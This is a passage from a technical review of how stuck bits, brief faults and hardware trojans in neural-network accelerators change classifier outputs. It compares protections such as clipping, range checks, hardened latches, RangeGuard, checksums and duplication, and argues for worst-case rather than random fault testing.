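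Exponent bits stuck at 0 had a negligible effect in most cases. Ait Alama and colleagues attribute this to normalised weights and activations, whose highest exponent bits are already 0. That explains the top bit but not the next one, which in FP32 is 1 for every magnitude from about 10⁻¹⁹ up to 2. In their example, fixing this second bit at 0 turns 1.25 into 1.25 × 2⁻⁶⁴. A better explanation is that an exponent bit stuck at 0, like one flipped from 1 to 0, can only move a number towards zero. The effect resembles a missing product, which networks tolerate well.

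Mantissa faults raised the error rate by less than 1% in relative terms in almost all cases, except for faults in the links that carry partial sums. Sign faults in weight registers and in the links that carry activations also had little effect.

### How often a defect produces a wrong result

A stuck wire inside a multiplier may change the result only for certain combinations of inputs. In *From Gates to SDCs*, Chatzopoulos, Papadimitriou and colleagues measured how often such defects reach a unit's output. They simulated the five integer adders and one integer multiplier of a processor core, chose 500 gates in each, and fixed each chosen gate first at 0 and then at 1 while the core ran 17 programs.

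Depending on the program, 90% to 98% of the adder faults and 65% to 98% of the multiplier faults produced at least one wrong result. For most programs, only about 1% of the multiplier's output bits were wrong. The share of wrong products can't be worked out from that figure, because the wrong bits could be spread across many products or concentrated in a few.

These percentages may not apply to an accelerator, because they come from 64-bit units in a general-purpose processor running programs other than neural networks. The distinction between occasional and constant errors still applies. Most defects will probably corrupt some product eventually, but on a given input a faulty unit may calculate most or all of the 64 products in the example layer correctly, so 64 is an upper limit on the number it corrupts.

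### One altered unit in a traffic-sign classifier

A hardware trojan can also sit in a unit that calculates no products. Sun, Halak and Kazmierski (2025), in *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, altered one processing unit at a time in accelerators for three compact image classifiers that recognise traffic signs. The ranges cover all three networks and both sets of signs:

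| Altered unit | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 4–9% |
| Convolution, normalisation or fully connected layer | 4–14% |
| Max pooling | 8–35% |
| ReLU6 | 68–91% |
| Final choice of class | 100% |

The alteration made the final unit select the smallest class score instead of the largest. Every answer was wrong even when all the products, activations and scores were correct, as in the clock-glitch attack on the comparison circuit.

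ReLU6 is a version of ReLU that caps activations at 6, and the alteration let them leave this range. In each layer of this type, 16 units shared the work, so in a layer with 32 maps of 32×32 activations, one unit handles 2,048 activations per image.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the convolutional and fully connected layers are robust to this kind of tampering. But in those layers they only lowered a multiplier's precision, so the deviations were small. They altered other layers differently, so the results don't separate the effect of the layer from that of the alteration, and they don't show that large errors in a convolution unit would be harmless. One stuck bit was enough to destroy VGG16's accuracy.

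### A fault that lasts one cycle

If the fault in the INT8 example is active for only one cycle, it corrupts at most one product. That raises the class score by 8.2, which is too little to overcome a margin of 20. If the fault stays active throughout the inference, it can corrupt five products in that sum and raise the score by 41. In floating point, one cycle can be enough, because a single wrong product can exceed any realistic margin.

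A short fault may also occur while the unit is idle and affect no product. According to Zhang, Gu and colleagues, an N×N array needs 2N + B cycles to multiply B input vectors by one tile of weights. For a 256×256 array, one input vector and 64 tiles, that is 64 × 513 = 32,832 cycles, and each unit multiplies a weight by an activation in only 64 of them. A fault in the multiplier during one random cycle therefore has about a 0.2% chance of affecting a product. With 1,000 input vectors in a batch, each unit is busy about 66% of the time.

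A momentary fault can also corrupt many products, because a weight register with a flipped bit stays wrong until the next weight arrives. In a batch of 1,000 input vectors, one flip can corrupt up to 1,000 products, one for each vector.

*ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) injected random single-cycle faults into an 8×8 INT8 array. On average, 0.55% of them changed the top class, with rates from 0.11% to 1.00% across ten networks. This is much less than the 34-point loss in the speech network, but the studies also differ in the number of faulty units, and the *ENFOR-SA* array kept the sums in place instead of the weights, so the gap can't be attributed to fault duration alone.

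Some permanent defects are active only now and then, for example at a certain temperature or for certain data. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) varied how often such faults were active across 7,664 training runs of small language models. With faults active in up to 1% of training steps, perplexity was statistically indistinguishable from that of fault-free training, while damage appeared at 5% and above. Later training steps can correct an occasional error, but nothing corrects a wrong answer after inference. A fault active during 1% of inferences can change at most 1% of the answers, so it barely affects test accuracy. However, changing each of those answers takes no more wrong products than if the fault were always active.

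### Reporting units, products and time separately

An assessment of faulty or tampered hardware should state three numbers separately: how many units are faulty, how many products they corrupt during one inference, and how long the fault is active. A circuit change that affects one wire is small in area, but it can corrupt thousands of products, and each can be wrong by a large amount. The cases above differ widely:

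| Case | Faulty units | Wrong products per inference | Active time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech network of Zhang, Gu and colleagues | 4 | up to 800 | always | accuracy falls from 74.1% to 39.7% |
| Final choice of class, Sun and colleagues | 1 | 0 | whole inference | every answer wrong |
| Stuck product bit in the INT8 example | 1 | up to 8 per class score | always | score up to 65.5 too high |
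| The same bit, wrong for one cycle | 1 | at most 1 | 1 cycle | score up to 8.2 too high |

If a study gives only the number of faulty units, the maximum number of wrong products can be calculated from the layer sizes and the schedule. A stuck bit leaves some products unchanged, so finding the actual number requires comparing each product with its correct value on the same input.

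## How range limits and checks raise the minimum

A stuck bit does most of its harm by making products far too large, so limiting the size of values is an obvious protection. In the last layer, closing a margin of m takes at least m/D wrong products, where D is the largest possible error in one product. Halving D doubles this bound.

### Clipping

In the earlier three-class example, A won with 4 points against 2 for B and 0 for C, and raising the third activation from 0 was enough to make B win. Suppose the hardware limits that activation to 1.2, while a fault can still set each of the others to anything from 0 to 6. Raising the third activation to 1.2 gives A 3.4, B 3.2 and C 0.6, so A still wins. No other single activation can change the answer either. But setting the third activation to 1.2 and the first to 0 gives A 1.4, B 2.2 and C 1.6, so B wins. The limit has raised the minimum number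 of corrupted activations from one to two.

Clipping helps less against faults that lower a value, because zero is a normal activation. If faults can only force activations to zero, it takes two of them to change the output in this example, with or without the limit.

Designs differ in what they do with a value above the limit. Some replace it with the limit, while *FT-ClipAct* (2019) and the clipping rule in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) replace it with zero. Zero is the better replacement for the third activation, whose correct value is 0. For the first activation, whose correct value is 2, using zero would gain C three points relative to A. Someone who can choose the corrupted value would pick one just below the limit, which neither rule would change.

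The general bound for activations in hidden layers depends on the square of D. With a margin of 10 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the earlier formula proves that changing the answer takes at least two wrong activations when deviations are limited to 6, and at least six when they are limited to 3.

Limits on activations don't protect products in the last layer, because those are computed after the last activation function. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* describes a similar problem with calculations between activation functions, so it restricts values in other layers too. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) tested limited activation functions against flipped weight bits, sometimes setting the limit to the largest activation seen in each layer on validation images. The limits made networks less vulnerable only in some cases. One likely reason is that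 a wrong convolutional weight can push thousands of activations up to the limit at once.

### Narrower formats and normalisation

A fixed-point format that replaces overflowing results with its largest value effectively clips every register. When Li and colleagues replaced AlexNet's wide-range 32-bit fixed-point format with the narrow-range one, their estimate of arithmetic failures fell from 0.42 to 0.002 per billion hours. This did not necessarily raise the minimum number of corrupted values needed to change the output. The narrow format still reaches 32, and AlexNet's highest class score without faults was 15.8, so one corrupted score could still become the highest. Li and colleagues also note that the remaining harmful errors are harder to detect because they look like normal values.

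Local response normalisation, which AlexNet uses, shrinks a huge activation and so reduces D for later layers. Li and colleagues recommend placing range checks after the normalisation to avoid alarms about errors it has already made harmless.

Layer normalisation, which is common in language models, can spread an error instead. It subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, both calculated from the current values. The values 1, −1, 1 and −1 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so they stay the same. If a fault changes the first value to 101, the mean becomes 25 and the standard deviation about 44, and the four outputs are 1.73, −0.59, −0.55 and −0.59. The error in the first value has shrunk from 100 to 0.73, but all four values are now wrong and the third has changed sign.

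In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found this effect when they corrupted the results of INT8 matrix multiplications in two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. The models were much more sensitive to errors in the multiplications whose results feed into normalisation than to errors in the others. The researchers then kept the total error constant and varied how many values it was spread across. In the multiplications before normalisation, the model tolerated only many small errors. Elsewhere it tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did serious damage.

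### Detecting values outside the normal range

A detector can report a suspicious value instead of changing it. Li and colleagues recorded the range of each layer's outputs on representative images and widened it by 10%. The host processor then checked each layer's outputs against this range while the accelerator worked on the next layer. Their headline result is 97.84% precision and 92.08% recall for selected networks and number formats. Across 180,000 random single-bit faults in three networks and four formats, precision averaged 90.21% and recall averaged 92.5%.

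Recall is the share of harmful faults that the detector caught, so it missed about 8%. Li and colleagues define precision unusually, as one minus the ratio of false alarms to all injected faults. Suppose 100 of 10,000 faults are harmful. At the reported recall and precision, the detector catches 92 of them and raises 216 false alarms, so only 30% of its alarms concern a harmful fault. Even so, they estimate that the detector would cut the failure rate of the Eyeriss accelerator by 96% in FP32 and 70% in FP16.

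A range check would miss the roughly 20% of AlexNet's harmful wrong activations that stayed within the normal range in FP16, unless the error grew out of range in a later layer. Anyone choosing the fault would choose one of these. With the 10% allowance, the check on AlexNet's class scores would accept scores up to about 17.4. Raising one losing score to 17 would pass the check and exceed every score in the fault-free runs, so the minimum would still be one corrupted value.

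### Hardened latches

Li and colleagues also considered latches with extra circuitry that makes them less likely to flip. The smallest of three designs takes 15% more area than an ordinary latch and fails 6.3 times less often, while the strongest takes 3.5 times the area and fails a million times less often. Using stronger designs for the more sensitive bits reduced AlexNet's estimated latch failure rate a hundredfold. This took about 20% more latch area in FP16 and 25% more in a 16-bit fixed-point format, though the percentage increase for the whole chip would be much smaller.

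Hardening makes harmful flips rarer, but it doesn't change the minimum number of corrupted products needed to change the network's output. A flip that still occurs does as much damage as before, and a hardened latch will still hold a wrong value that a payload sends it.

### RangeGuard

Range limits can also reduce the number of check bits needed for error correction in memory. Graphics chips typically have 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, which is too few to restore a burst of 32 wrong bits exactly. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) uses the check bits to protect only the approximate size of each number.

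In its simplest example, RangeGuard sorts numbers into four ranges by magnitude: below 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and 8 or more. When storing a block, the memory calculates check bits from the range labels and then discards the labels. When reading the block, it works out the labels again from the data, and an error-correcting code finds the wrong ones. RangeGuard replaces each value whose label was wrong with a typical value from the correct range. If a flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, the label changes from the first range to the fourth, and RangeGuard restores 0.5. It might replace a damaged 3.5 with 2, which is wrong by only 1.5.

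One version uses 16 ranges for each BF16 number and corrects the labels in one damaged 32-bit region per block. The other uses four ranges and corrects the labels in two damaged regions. In a billion simulated trials per fault type, the first version handled every single fault smaller than a whole block. When two faults hit the same block, it reported between 5% and 25% of cases as uncorrectable, depending on the faults. When a fault damaged the whole block, it failed to detect about 0.002% of cases.

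Ko and colleagues also injected random memory faults into three networks, with 100 runs for each error rate:

| Network | Accuracy falls sharply without protection | Accuracy stays near normal with RangeGuard |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | around 10⁻⁸ | up to 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | around 10⁻¹⁰ | up to 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-1B | around 10⁻¹⁰ | up to 10⁻⁶ |

The figures are the share of bits that are wrong. RangeGuard needs no extra memory and slowed a simulated graphics chip by 0.008%. The circuits for the two versions occupy 11,100 and 5,000 square micrometres in a 28-nanometre process, a tiny part of a modern chip.

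By design, the check misses some errors. It allows a change from 0.01 to 1.9 because both values are in the first range, and the simplified version misses flipped signs because it checks only the exponent. The top range in the example has no upper limit, so a single flip can turn 9 into about 1.7 × 10²⁰ without changing its label. The claim that every remaining error is bounded therefore does not hold for this table. Few values in these networks fall in the top range, which may be why random tests did not expose the problem.

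Like other memory codes, RangeGuard does not catch a wrong activation that comes from a faulty multiplier.

### Checksums on matrix multiplication

A checksum can catch a wrong result that looks normal. For example, multiplying a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The hardware can also get these sums by first adding up the rows of the second matrix, which gives 11 and 15. It then multiplies the first matrix by these to get 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

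Suppose the product 2 × 8 comes out as 20 instead of 16. The first row of the result becomes (19, 26) and adds up to 45 instead of 41, so the check shows an error of 4. A second checksum, which counts the first column once and the second column twice, can locate the error. It should be 63 but is 71, an error of 8. Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, so the error is in the second column, and subtracting 4 from 26 restores the correct 22. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes this method, which assumes at most one error per row.

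Suppose one row of the last layer's result holds the class scores 12, 9 and −3, which add up to 18. A plain checksum detects any single wrong score because the sum changes. But lowering the first score by 2 and raising the second by 2 gives 10, 11 and −3, which also add up to 18. The second class now has the highest score and the checksum misses the change, so a plain checksum raises the minimum from one wrong product to two. The weighted checksum would detect this pair of errors, because the weighted sum rises from 21 to 23. Getting past both checksums takes three wrong scores, such as 10.5, 12 and −4.5.

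This count assumes that faults don't affect the checking circuit. If a fault can also suppress the alarm, one wrong product and one wrong alarm signal are enough for an undetected error, however many checksums there are. Checksums also miss a corrupted activation if both calculations read it, because the results still agree. A corrupted weight causes a mismatch only if the hardware uses weight sums computed before the corruption.

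Some integer checksums save space by keeping only a remainder. Napolean and colleagues describe one that keeps the remainder after division by 239. It catches any single bit flip in an accumulator, because a flip changes the sum by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 239. It misses deviations that are multiples of 239, such as 40,152 steps (168 × 239). In the earlier INT8 example, a margin of 20 was 40,000 steps, so a single sum that was off by 40,152 steps would change the answer without being caught.

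Floating-point checksums can also miss small errors. The two calculations round differently, so they disagree slightly even on healthy hardware, and the check has to ignore small differences. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured this effect using BF16 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 random numbers. With a threshold meant to cause about one false alarm per million multiplications, the check caught 304 of 400 single exponent flips, 156 of 200 sign flips, and none of 600 cases with flips in the lowest mantissa bits.

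For these matrices, Khosla's threshold is about 13 per row, while a typical result has a magnitude of about 20. Someone choosing the error could therefore usually change one result by 10 without triggering an alarm. A smaller last layer would have a lower threshold, so an assessor has to compare that layer's threshold with its margins.

Gao and colleagues calculate a threshold for each row from the means and extremes of the data. In tests with BF16, their check caught every flip in the four highest exponent bits and over 99% in the fifth-highest, but only 36% to 70% in the second-lowest. They also calculate that checking sums in FP32, before the hardware rounds them to 16 bits, makes the threshold about a thousand times finer.

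Results from defective hardware are less encouraging. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Khosla, Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found that an FP32 checksum missed the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty machines, apparently because the errors were small compared with the matrices. The machines were training language models, so the result doesn't show whether such errors could change a classifier's answer.

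Checksums add relatively little overhead. Gao and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 11.98% on Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. Xie and colleagues reported that their integer version uses 1.42% more circuit area and 1.79% more power. However, it is designed to ignore errors that do little harm to average performance, so it can ignore an error that changes a particular answer.

Activation functions need a separate check because they don't preserve sums. The values 3 and −5 add up to −2, but ReLU turns them into 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The final choice of class also needs a check, and a second circuit can confirm that no class scores higher than the reported one. For a thousand classes this takes 999 comparisons, which is negligible compared with the billions of products in a large network.

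### Running the calculation twice

Duplication covers all these steps at once. Two chips process the same input, and the system accepts the answer only if they agree. If one wrong product can change either chip's answer, changing the accepted answer takes at least two, one on each chip, and both must lead to the same wrong class. As with checksums, this assumes that the comparison works.

The chips have to be independent. Running the calculation twice on one chip catches most brief faults, but a permanently faulty unit can produce the same error both times. Two chips from the same tampered design may also fail together. An undetected error would still require two wrong products, but one change to the design could cause both.

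Comparing only the final classes avoids alarms about errors that disappear before the output. It also avoids most trouble with rounding. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) notes that rounding depends on how a library divides up the work. Two healthy chips could still disagree on the class when the top two scores are nearly tied.

Running a computation twice roughly doubles its arithmetic, but the measured overhead depends on how much of the network is duplicated. In *FT-Transformer* (2025), duplication added an average overhead of 62.5% in a test on attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. Restricting values added 14.3% in the same test, and checksums added 10.5% in a related one. Gao and colleagues give an overhead of over 200% for duplication, but they do not describe a test of it.

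### Random tests and worst-case claims

Li, Ko, Gao, Khosla and their colleagues all tested their protections with random faults. Such tests can show that a protection makes failures rarer if the injected faults resemble real ones. Tung and colleagues found in simulations that single bit flips often do not resemble real faults. The errors in their simulations also tended to recur at regular intervals across the output.

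Random tests are much weaker evidence about the minimum, because 3,000 trials cover at most 0.14% of the pairs in a layer of 2,048 activations. Testing the finished chip doesn't solve this problem either, because a hardware trojan that rarely activates can pass ordinary functional tests, as Lee and colleagues point out.

A better test uses full knowledge of the protection to search for the worst fault, including values just inside each limit, errors that cancel in the checksums, and faults in the checking circuit. If the search finds no harmful set of k wrong values, the claim that the network tolerates k wrong values is more plausible but still unproven.

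For products in the last layer, the sorting procedure or the margin formula can prove the claim. For hidden layers, the mixed-integer program described earlier can include the protections as constraints. A clip becomes a limit on a value, and a checksum becomes a requirement that the deviations in each row add up to less than the threshold. The proof also has to state which inputs it covers and whether the checking circuits can fail, and engineers have to confirm that the chip enforces the limits.
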